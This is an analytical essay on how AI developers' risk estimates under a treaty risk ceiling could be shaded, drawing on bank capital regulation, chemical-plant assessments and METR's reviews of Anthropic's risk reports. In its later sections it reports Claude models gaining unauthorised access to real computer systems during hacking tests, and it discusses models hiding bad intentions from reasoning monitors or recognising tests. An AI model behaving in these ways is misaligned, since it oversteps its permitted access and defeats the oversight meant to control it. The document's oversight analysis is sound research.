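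Suppose two companies release equally capable models, and either model alone would create a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack. If each company measures its risk against a world that already has the other's model, rather than a world with neither, its release may add almost nothing, because the same attackers could use either model. Both companies can then report a marginal risk near zero and stay under a ceiling on marginal risk, while the world faces at least a 1% yearly chance of such an attack.

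Even the claim that a company's model adds almost no risk when a more dangerous one is available depends on conditions that may not hold. Attackers must know about the more dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain no advantage from using both models together. Williams and colleagues, who set out these conditions, think the last is unlikely to hold. The argument is weaker still for accidents, because a second unsafe model reaches more users. A company also has to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside, when it may struggle to assess its own.

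They think risk could rise suddenly, if one careless company gives all the others a reason to relax, or gradually, through a "boiling frog" effect in which each small increase looks acceptable. This gradual rise resembles salami tactics, except that each company may be responsible for only one of the increases. They also find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules by arguing that a competitor had killed more people.

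As with salami tactics, a treaty could avoid most of this by measuring the total increase from a fixed baseline. But as criminals and defenders both adopt AI, analysts will find it harder to say what either would have done without it.

### Middle estimates, upper bounds and safeguards that fail together

An analyst who is unsure of a probability has to decide which figure to report. Suppose the median estimate for a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, with a 90% interval from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean is about 2.7 in 10,000, because the high values raise the average more than the low values reduce it. If the ceiling is 2 in 10,000, the developer passes when the analyst reports the median and fails when the analyst reports the mean. The upper end of the interval is five times the ceiling.

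The mean is the right figure for expected harm, but a cautious regulator might ask for the upper end of the uncertainty interval. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require upper-bound estimates. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a safety margin to allow for such uncertainty, but Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that companies' frameworks often omit one. Asking for an upper bound does not solve the problem on its own, because the developer also chooses how wide the interval is, and an overconfident analyst will report an upper bound that is too low.

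A developer can also lower its risk estimate by assuming that its safeguards fail independently. Suppose it vets its customers, filters dangerous requests and monitors accounts, and each of these measures misses 10% of attackers. If the failures are independent, only one attacker in 1,000 gets past all three. But the same skills may help an attacker defeat every measure. If 2% of attackers can defeat all three, about 20 in 1,000 get through, even though each measure still misses 10% when tested separately.

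Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, and that this is "rarely justified". Analysts often leave out the relationships between parameters because they lack the data to estimate them all. Five parameters have ten pairs that might be related, and ten parameters have 45. A developer can adopt the same simplification because it is standard practice, and benefit from it.

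### Choosing the experts

When data are lacking, analysts ask experts, and the estimate can depend heavily on which experts they ask. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting other events, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 3% for the AI experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters, according to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Under a ceiling of 1%, the choice of panel would determine whether the median estimate complied. The AI experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 12% or more and a quarter giving 0.25% or less.

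The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, and were paid if they succeeded, but few changed their minds. A developer that knows this can predict a panel's answer from who is on it. The developer could appoint well-qualified optimists, let them work independently, and report the result truthfully.

Some researchers now also ask language models to play the part of experts. These simulated panels are cheap to run, so a developer could run many and submit the lowest estimate. Jackson and colleagues raise the further problem that the estimates would come from the same kind of system whose risks they are supposed to measure.

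### Per model, per company or per year

A ceiling must also specify what it applies to, because risks add up across models just as they do across developers. Williams and colleagues note that if one model carries a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second such model could double the risk. A ceiling of 1% per model would allow both. It would also give a company a reason to release six specialised models instead of one general model, as long as each stayed below the limit. Risks can add up unchecked within a single model too, because companies, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, mostly use their frameworks to decide whether to accept each risk separately and leave the total unstated or implicit.

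In the cybercrime example, the result depends heavily on whether harm is measured per incident or per year. The $1 billion benchmark in California's law refers to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues use it as a rough yardstick for a yearly total. About 73% of their $67.9 billion total comes from high-volume crimes, none of which would come close to $1 billion alone. In their table, only attacks on critical infrastructure and strategic attacks on a national scale cause more than $1 billion per success. Their figures imply about 0.0026 such successes a year from the added attacks, or roughly one every 380 years. The same assumptions therefore produce either a yearly harm 68 times the benchmark or a fairly remote chance of a billion-dollar incident. The second result depends almost entirely on the estimates for those two types of attack, for which they had the least evidence.

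### Shading, optimism and disagreement

A developer that calculates the risk in several ways and submits the lowest result is shading its estimate deliberately. Another may calculate it once, using favourable assumptions that seem natural to its staff because they believe in their own safeguards. Williams and colleagues warn that biases may lead companies to overestimate their own safety measures, and that competition can make this worse. A third developer's low estimate may be right, or wrong for reasons unrelated to its interests. Most of the superforecasters, for example, gave much lower figures than the AI experts, even though they had no model to sell.

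Readers can't tell from the estimate alone which of these happened, but the pattern of assumptions may help. If an analyst makes five independent judgements, each as likely to raise the result as to lower it, all five will favour the developer about 3% of the time. A report in which every doubtful choice favours release therefore deserves more suspicion than Anterola and colleagues' estimate, where ignoring defenders raises the total and ignoring existing criminals' use of the model lowers it. This test can't separate deliberate shading from sincere optimism, because both push the result in the same direction, but draft calculations and internal messages might. Banking and chemical-plant regulation offer firmer evidence of how far estimates diverge, because outsiders can compare several estimates of the same risk.

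The developer's motive may not matter much to a treaty body, because the same remedy works for optimists and cheats. The body could specify the scenarios, baseline, percentile and unit of account, and appoint the experts itself. The developer would then supply only facts, such as test results and the number of users. The body could also require the developer to publish the result under less favourable assumptions. If the conclusion changes, everyone can see which assumption is responsible.

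Setting common assumptions would move much of the argument to the treaty body, where governments would lobby for the ones that suited their companies. Official scenarios would also go out of date quickly, and a developer could take advantage of any danger they left out. But governments would argue over the assumptions before anyone knew exactly which models would benefit, and the result would apply to every developer at once.

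### Whether to put numbers on AI risk at all

Some critics would reject such risk estimates altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but AI-caused extinction has no precedent. The second is to derive it from a reliable theory. Astronomers can partly do this for asteroids, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to extrapolate to large ones, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which the essay describes as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

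Forecasters' track records can't show that these judgements are reliable. In the essay's example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports anything below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this forecaster was worse. A good record on elections is therefore weak evidence that someone can distinguish a risk of 1% from one in a million. According to the essay, governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on such figures.

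*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post from the organisation SaferAI, argues for quantifying AI risk. A company that says its safeguards reduce risk to an acceptable level has already judged probability, severity and what counts as acceptable. The post suggests that some companies may do this privately and withhold the figures because numbers seem unserious. It calls leaving the estimates implicit "much worse", because outsiders cannot challenge them and competitive pressure is likely to make them too low. It cites nuclear power, where the first estimates were poor but publishing them let outsiders criticise the methods and engineers improve them.

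These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the essay is about extinction, while SaferAI chose cyberattacks for its first detailed model. Cybercrime happens constantly and leaves records, so there would be some evidence for setting a ceiling on ordinary cyber losses, even though estimates of cybercrime's cost differ tenfold. There would be very little evidence for setting a ceiling on extinction risk. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against outcomes, because the catastrophes haven't happened.

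*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes that assessors place each risk in a broad band, such as a tenfold range of probability, and record the evidence and assumptions behind that choice. The bands avoid false precision, and the record lets a reviewer check the reasoning. A developer near the edge of a band could still game the assessment by shifting its estimate slightly. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) also calls for quantitative thresholds that account for uncertainty, so that people can tell when a model is getting close to one.

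The essay objects to governments using *high* estimates to justify restrictions, and puts the burden of proof on those who want the restrictions. Its conclusion doesn't address the fact that under a risk ceiling the burden falls on the developer, who needs a *low* estimate to get permission. If nobody can justify an estimate of a 10% chance of catastrophe, nobody can justify an estimate of one in 10,000 either, and the developer fails to make its case. Critics of such estimates may reasonably reply that this would turn the ceiling into a ban on everything, which is a good argument against adopting one.

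SaferAI's reply argues persuasively that companies should publish their risk estimates. Its case for making legal permission depend on those estimates is weaker, because a binding ceiling also gives developers a reason to shade them.

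## What banking and chemical-plant regulation show about shaded risk estimates

Banks have had a similar incentive since 2007. Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the losses when borrowers default. Under the 1988 Basel Accord, an international agreement, a bank needed capital equal to 8% of any unsecured loan to a company, however safe the company was. Basel II, which replaced it, let banks with approved risk models estimate the probability that a borrower would default within a year, and a formula converted that estimate into a capital requirement. For a borrower with a default probability of 0.38%, the requirement falls from 8% to about 5.2%.

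A higher risk estimate makes a loan more expensive for the bank but doesn't forbid it, so this isn't a risk ceiling. Still, a bank with little capital to spare may be unable to make the loan unless the estimate is low, which creates much the same temptation to shade it.

### The same borrower, assessed twice

Economists have exposed shading by finding cases where banks assessed the same borrower under different incentives.

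Germany introduced the new rules gradually, which made it a good test. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million from 2008 to 2012. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the sample adopted the new approach, and they had to wait for supervisors to approve the risk model for each loan portfolio. If a company borrowed from two of these banks, one bank's estimate might already determine how much capital it had to hold against its loan, while the other's did not yet. Both banks were estimating the same company's chance of default over the next year.

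When a bank's risk estimate determined its capital requirement, the estimate was 22 to 29% lower than when it did not. Correcting that gap would raise the capital requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5%.

Actual defaults confirmed that these estimates were too low. For loans under their own models, the banks predicted an average default rate of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% defaulted each year. For loans still awaiting approval to move to those models, they predicted 2.6%, and between 1.9% and 2.6% defaulted. The financial crisis can't easily explain this, since both groups of loans went through it. Banks understated risk most, proportionally, for the quarter of loans that looked safest, where they reported an average default probability of 0.06% but 0.53% defaulted. The capital formula is steepest for such borrowers, so a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital.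 Behn and colleagues calculate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, an increase of 76%, if they had used actual default rates for the unsecured part of these loans.

Interest rates suggest that the banks knew these loans were risky. They charged 8.8% on average on loans under their own models, compared with 7.9% on other loans. Optimistic estimates would accumulate in the register even without any shading, because a bank whose model is too optimistic about a company will tend to offer it the best terms and win its business. But such a bank should charge less interest, not more. The evidence is limited, because the researchers had to infer interest rates from other data and could do so for only a small part of the sample.

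The understatement was worse for loans made after the reform than for loans made just before it, so banks did not simply cut their estimates once a portfolio switched to the new rules. Supervisors would have noticed that. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have left out unfavourable information that depends on judgement, such as doubts about a company's management.

Supervisors missed this even though they had approved every model, each only after the bank had used it for at least three years. They checked hundreds of models one at a time, so each check involved relatively few defaults, and they didn't see the interest rates. The economists could pool nearly 238,000 yearly observations of loans under the banks' own models and look for a pattern.

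In the United States, several banks often share one large loan, and the largest banks must each report their own estimate of the borrower's default probability to regulators. *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared 15 banks' estimates with the median estimate for the same loan, across 14,870 shared loans between 2010 and 2013. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities. Estimates from a bank with little capital and one with plenty differed by as much as one percentage point, enough to change the capital required for a typical loan by about a third.

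To test whether banks with little capital are just bolder and sincerely see less risk, Plosser and Santos followed each bank over time. They found that a bank's estimates still tended to be lower when it had less capital. The effect was stronger for private companies, about which outsiders know less. The estimates of poorly capitalised banks also explained less of the variation in the interest rates those banks charged, which suggests that the banks left out information they used when pricing the loans.

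The two studies differ on where shading is worst. Behn and colleagues found it among the safest borrowers and argue that a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital there. Plosser and Santos found more among risky borrowers and argue that banks need a bigger cut there to save the same amount. Both results could be right, since a large percentage cut in a tiny probability is small in absolute terms. But if the same formula can explain either pattern, neither is strong evidence of motive. The link with capital is more convincing because it appears in both countries.

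Differences between banks' estimates aren't enough to prove shading either. Firestone and Rezende (2013) compared nine large US banks' estimates for loans they had in common, including the share of a loan the bank would lose if the borrower defaulted. These loss estimates differed so much that, for identical loans, the most cautious bank would need twice as much capital as the least cautious. But some banks may be better than others at recovering their money. A company's probability of default is the same whoever lends to it, so it is a better basis for comparison.

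### Estimates checked against trading losses

Banks also estimate the risk of their trading in shares, bonds and other assets. They report value-at-risk, a daily loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in 100. An outsider can check this estimate against the bank's own daily profits and losses, without comparing it to another bank's. If the estimate is accurate, losses should exceed it about 0.63 times a quarter.

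Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, counted these excess losses in 497 quarterly observations of large American, European and Canadian banks from 2002 to 2013. Banks averaged 0.09 a quarter before the financial crisis and 1.52 in 2007–09, so the overall average of 0.54 makes their risk estimates look more reliable than they were during the crisis. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower (a typical amount of variation), it had 1.17 more excess losses in the following quarter. Riskier trading alone wouldn't explain this, because an honest bank that takes more risk also reports a higher value-at-risk.

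Begley and colleagues used a threshold in the Basel rules to check whether banks that were short of capital in the crisis simply had worse models. A bank with up to four excess losses in a year faces no penalty, but a fifth brings closer scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank with four therefore has a strong reason to report carefully, which weakens after the fifth because the bank has already incurred much of the penalty. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many excess losses in the next quarter as banks just below it, and model quality seems unlikely to change so abruptly at that point. An AI treaty that put most of its penalty on the first bad estimate might similarly weaken the incentive to be honest about the next one.

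JPMorgan Chase reduced its reported risk much more quickly. In January 2012 its Chief Investment Office, which held huge positions in credit derivatives (contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts), was exceeding its value-at-risk limit. The bank then adopted a new model that roughly halved the office's reported risk, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013). The office was back under its limit without selling anything, and it went on to lose at least $6.2 billion that year.

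The bank's inquiry later found arithmetic errors in the new model's spreadsheets, so incompetence explains part of the reduction. The timing is still suspicious, because the bank had a strong reason to welcome a lower figure and little reason to look for errors in it. If the rules had required the bank to report both models' results for several months after the change, the sudden drop would have been obvious.

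Regulators already had other warnings. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going*, an account of the Senate investigation, reports that the London office broke its risk limits 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The bank's reports to its regulator showed hundreds of these breaches, but officials said they had been concentrating on parts of the bank they considered riskier.

### Seven teams and one ammonia plant

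Honest experts can also disagree widely. Between 1998 and 2001, a European project called ASSURANCE asked seven teams to analyse the same ammonia storage plant, which had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes and ten smaller pressurised tanks. The teams included research institutes, a consultancy and Britain's safety regulator. Every team had the same documents, a site visit and a chance to question the staff. The project was a research exercise, so no permit depended on the result.

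*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compares six teams' estimates of how often various accidents would happen. For a break in the connection used to unload ammonia trucks, the estimates ranged from about once in 270 years to once in 6.7 million years, a 25,000-fold difference. A seventh team counted the safeguards that would have to fail and didn't estimate probabilities.

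Some of the disagreement was about basic facts of the plant. The teams' estimates for one pipe differed by a factor of 20,000, partly because they assumed lengths from 10 to 900 metres and disagreed about how often the plant used the pipe. When the organisers fixed both assumptions, the difference shrank to a factor of six.

Lauridsen and colleagues describe the remaining differences as mostly 10- to 100-fold, except for the truck connection, where the estimates differed 14,000-fold. But their figures also show a 3,100-fold difference for the rupture of a truck's tank, larger than in the first round. The highest estimate for the truck connection came from a team that split the accident into four possible causes. The team could find failure data for only one of them, and its guesses for the other three made up most of the total. Leaving those three out would have given a much lower figure.

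These differences would have affected decisions about where people could live. Under Dutch rules, the yearly risk of death for someone living permanently near a new plant could be at most one in a million. Five teams produced comparable maps of where the risk exceeded that level. If the areas are treated as circles, their radii ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, so a house 1,200 metres away would have been allowed under three of the maps but not the other two. The choice of team could therefore have decided whether the house was allowed, just as the choice of experts could decide the result of a panel on AI risk.

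The teams agreed much better on which accidents were most and least likely. A regulator could use such a ranking to decide which safeguards to improve first, but enforcing a risk ceiling requires absolute probabilities, on which the teams disagreed most. Asking each team for an upper bound might not help much. Lauridsen and colleagues cite an earlier European exercise in which the teams' error ranges were much narrower than the differences between their estimates.

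When estimates differ this much, shading is hard to detect. Suppose two analysts assess the same risk and the ratio between their estimates typically varies by a factor of ten in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). One of them also shades every estimate by 25%, about as much as the German banks did. An outsider would need roughly 250 pairs of estimates before the average difference was twice its standard error, a common test for ruling out chance. Economists can find that many pairs in a loan register, but there are far fewer frontier AI models.

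### A floor under the estimate

In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets these standards, agreed to limit how much banks can gain from using their own models. A bank totals its assets, weighted by risk, once with its own models and once with the standard method. It may use its own total, but nothing below 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard method gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €50 billion, the bank must calculate its required capital from €72.5 billion.

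This floor limits shading without anyone having to prove that it happened. But a bank whose honest result is €90 billion can still shade it down to €72.5 billion. And a bank whose honest result is €50 billion gains nothing from its safer loans once it reaches the floor, so it has less reason to avoid riskier ones.

The German figures suggest that the floor would have missed much of the understatement. After accounting for collateral, the average capital requirement was about 3.9 per 100 lent under the banks' own models and 4.9 under the standard method. The first figure is 80% of the second, so it would have met the floor. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different loans and the standard method has since changed.

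A floor on the capital required for each loan would have corrected more of the shading. For unsecured loans to the borrowers that looked safest, the banks' estimates implied capital of 1.9 per 100 lent, whereas actual defaults implied 6.1. A floor set at 72.5% of the standard requirement of 8 would have raised the 1.9 to 5.8. But the Basel floor applies to a bank's total, so heavily shaded estimates for some loans can go uncorrected if the requirements on others are high enough.

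In an AI treaty, a floor at 72.5% of the standard calculation would leave almost no room for a developer's own evidence. Suppose the standard calculation puts the yearly probability of catastrophe at one in 1,000, and the treaty's ceiling is one in 10,000. The developer's estimate could never count as less than 7.25 in 10,000, so the developer would fail however good its safeguards were. It could pass if the floor dropped to 10%, but then it could also shade its estimate up to tenfold. The parties would also first have to agree on a standard calculation, and none exists for AI catastrophes.

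### Prescribed software in the Netherlands

The Netherlands went further and left analysts little choice of method. In 2008 Dutch law prescribed a single program, Safeti-NL, for calculating the risks that hazardous sites pose to their neighbours, and a manual for using it. Officials wanted two analysts assessing the same plant to get nearly the same answer. Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues explain that the prescribed method underlies decisions with major consequences for industry, land use and public safety.

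With an official model, operators can no longer choose a favourable one, but any error in it affects every site. The ASSURANCE teams assumed that anywhere from 8% to 60% of the refrigerated ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank broke and spilled it onto water. An official model has to use a single value. If that value were 8% and the truth were 60%, every port using the model would understate the danger, and nobody would see the disagreement that might have prompted a check.

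Official methods also become outdated. The Dutch national health institute, RIVM, maintains the Dutch methods and aims to keep them in line with current science, according to its *Risk calculation methods*. It issued a new version of the main program in 2025, but when it reviewed the method for warehouses that store packaged chemicals, the last update dated from 2009. Better science can change the calculated risk and therefore where people may build houses. RIVM's *Framework for the adjustment of the quantitative risk assessment methodology* sets out the steps for changing a method, so that the authorities and others involved know what to expect. An AI treaty would need a much faster process, because a 16-year-old method would predate every system it was supposed to assess.

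If a treaty prescribed the program and all the assumptions, its risk ceiling would in effect become a measured line, because an inspector would only have to check that the developer entered the right facts and ran the right program. The developer would then have a reason to improve only what the program counted. For example, if the program gave every safeguard of a certain type the same failure rate, a developer would get no credit for building a more reliable one.

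When regulators set only some of the inputs to a risk estimate, firms may shade the others instead. Basel II had a simpler version, in which regulators set most of the values and banks estimated only the probability of default, and an advanced version, in which banks also estimated how much they would lose if a borrower defaulted. From 2010 to 2012, banks understated default probabilities more under the simpler version. Under the advanced version, their capital requirements tended to be lower even though they lost more on the loans. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks that estimated more values may have preferred to shade those that were harder to check, though they couldn't firmly establish the differences between the two versions.

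They also doubt that the problem would disappear if supervisors wrote the models. Banks would still learn which borrowers' risk an official model underestimated and could lend more to those borrowers.

### What banks have that AI developers lack

The banking studies depend on data that AI developers can't provide. Banks make thousands of similar loans, and some of the borrowers default every year. Several banks may lend to the same company, and the interest rates they charge give an independent clue to how risky they really think it is. But there are only a few frontier AI developers, each mostly assesses its own models, and nobody has observed the kind of catastrophe a risk ceiling would be meant to prevent.

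A treaty body could create some of these comparisons by paying several teams to assess the same AI model, as in ASSURANCE. The results would show how much honest estimates differ and which assumptions cause the differences. But if the estimates differed 100-fold, a developer could halve its own and still look moderate.

Even with good data, economists needed years to find the shading. Basel II took effect in Germany in 2007, and all three research teams released the first versions of their studies in 2014. An AI developer could replace its models many times in seven years. A regulator that discovered a bad estimate after that long could not correct it by requiring more capital.

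## Outside reviews of AI developers' own risk assessments

A treaty body could avoid such a delay by sending people into a company before it releases a model. Some companies already allow this voluntarily. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. Anthropic gave METR material that the public can't see.

A reviewer may find that the company's conclusion is wrong, agree with the conclusion but find the evidence for it weak, or be unable to check the evidence or show it to anyone else. METR has found a few wrong statements, but mostly weak or hidden evidence. Anthropic also tends to put its conclusions in words such as "very low", and a reviewer who agrees with that has not confirmed that the risk is below, say, one in 10,000 a year.

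### A survey of 16 employees

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had become too capable for most of its autonomy tests, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

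METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey's design. The lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was one in 1,000. The survey opened with a statement that employees' answers would help rule the next risk level out or in. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

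Five employees at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. This may well be true, but Anthropic checked only the answers that implied higher risk. Suppose four people misread a question, two in each direction. Contacting only those with worrying answers would correct the two mistakes that overstated the risk and leave the two that understated it.

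One of the five never answered the question directly. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no, when it should have reported 15 answers below 50% and one non-answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error and wrote a second version of its review on that basis, but advised readers to use the original. The error was too small to change the conclusion, and METR learned of it only because Anthropic described the follow-up conversations.

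METR agreed that the risk was very low but called the evidence inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if Anthropic's report had been its only evidence. It relied partly on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and partly on the absence of credible reports, over months of public use, that the model was automating a dangerous field of research. An inspector deciding whether to allow a release wouldn't have evidence from public use.

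Most of the flaws in the survey would make the model look less capable, as an outsider would expect if Anthropic had shaded its estimate. But METR was looking for reasons to doubt a low estimate, so it was less likely to list flaws that pushed the other way. Anthropic had also disclosed the five initial answers in its public safety report on the model, which it would hardly have done if it were trying to hide them. METR saw only summaries of the follow-ups, but had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. Sincere optimism explains the survey at least as well as deliberate shading does.

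### Low risk because the models are limited

Anthropic's August 2026 report covered a different danger, that a model could cause a catastrophe by acting against its developers' intentions. The company called this risk low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

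One of the eight main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that nobody knows about and that affects their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experience with adversarial training, an examination of how it trained these models, and an assessment of their behaviour. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they don't all fail for the same reason. A model that recognises when it is being tested could undermine more than one of them, and Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its assessment.

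Jurkovic and colleagues tended to agree that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

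A low risk estimate that depends on a model's limited capabilities can quickly become wrong. In a hypothetical example, a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned, and a badly misaligned model has a one-in-10,000 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe. The overall risk is one in 100,000. If the next model is just as likely to be misaligned but has a one-in-100 chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to one in 1,000. A company that reused an argument that was correct for the first model could understate the second model's risk by a factor of 100.

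A year earlier, METR had also relied partly on limited capabilities when it agreed that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it accepted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was unreliable on complex tasks, especially those requiring more than tens of minutes of independent work. It was less convinced that Anthropic's tests would reveal hidden aims, because a model might learn to conceal them without ever reasoning about it in writing.

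### Errors that came out through questions

In that 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. Several concerned the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad behaviour. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to omit them, and the monitors will miss them. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

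An outsider's question exposed Anthropic's mistake about its own training because the company was willing to look again. METR could not directly verify some of Anthropic's other answers, including estimates of how much effective compute had increased over earlier models. METR also wanted to check for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the company's.

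A single interview is a weak check. If one employee in 20 knew about a problem and would admit it, interviewing one employee at random would have a 5% chance of uncovering it, and interviewing 15 would have a 54% chance.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can also lead a company to find its own errors. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic disclosed three in July after searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

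The fourth incident happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on that model in March, with access to an unredacted copy. The reviewers could not have asked about the incident because Anthropic did not find it until five months after the review.

### Evidence that the public can't see

METR had its best access between 12 August and 29 October 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project and held about 15 interviews. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems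 or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Its main measurement gave a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

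METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can check only part of the assessment. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a good reason, since publishing better methods could worsen the danger METR was studying. METR could still publish its main conclusions freely, and it listed which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have reached a different conclusion.

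Redactions limited earlier reviews much less. METR considered the redactions in Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report small and justified. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the redacted information did not matter to the conclusions except where METR noted otherwise. The speed of a company's research is probably harder to discuss in public because the best evidence about it is also commercially valuable.

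The public and private versions of Anthropic's August report also described the speed-up from AI differently. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version acknowledged a significant speed-up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

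Of everything METR found, this looks most like shading. The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the company's doubt about whether the figure was above or below two. That doubt mattered to readers because an earlier Anthropic policy had set its threshold at two years' progress in one. But Anthropic seems to have sincerely thought its estimate was too high, and it gave METR the document that revealed the omission.

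METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

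A treaty with a similar threshold would have to specify whether it counts all acceleration or only acceleration caused by AI. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the speed by a factor of 1.8. The company would then be under a limit of doubling if only AI's contribution counted, but would have reached it if all acceleration did.

### What redaction means for a treaty inspector

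Some inspection rules already protect secrets. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state facing a surprise inspection may cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show that it is complying. This works well if the secrets have little to do with what the inspectors are looking for. In a study of automated AI research, however, the training methods and internal results that a developer wants to keep secret are also the evidence that reviewers need.

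A company would also worry about who the inspectors were. If a treaty let Chinese inspectors study an American company's best methods, or the reverse, it could speed up the race it was meant to slow. The parties might therefore appoint a small international team to see everything and publish only its verdict. Other governments would learn whether the company had passed but would have to trust the team's judgement.

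Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders can't tell whether an evaluator did a good job if it publishes only a high-level verdict, which makes it easier for companies to choose friendly evaluators. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers need only trust that the evaluators aren't lying. A treaty could partly substitute for publication by giving the same confidential evidence to a second team, appointed by different governments, and publishing any disagreement. It could also require the company to release the evidence once its methods were out of date.

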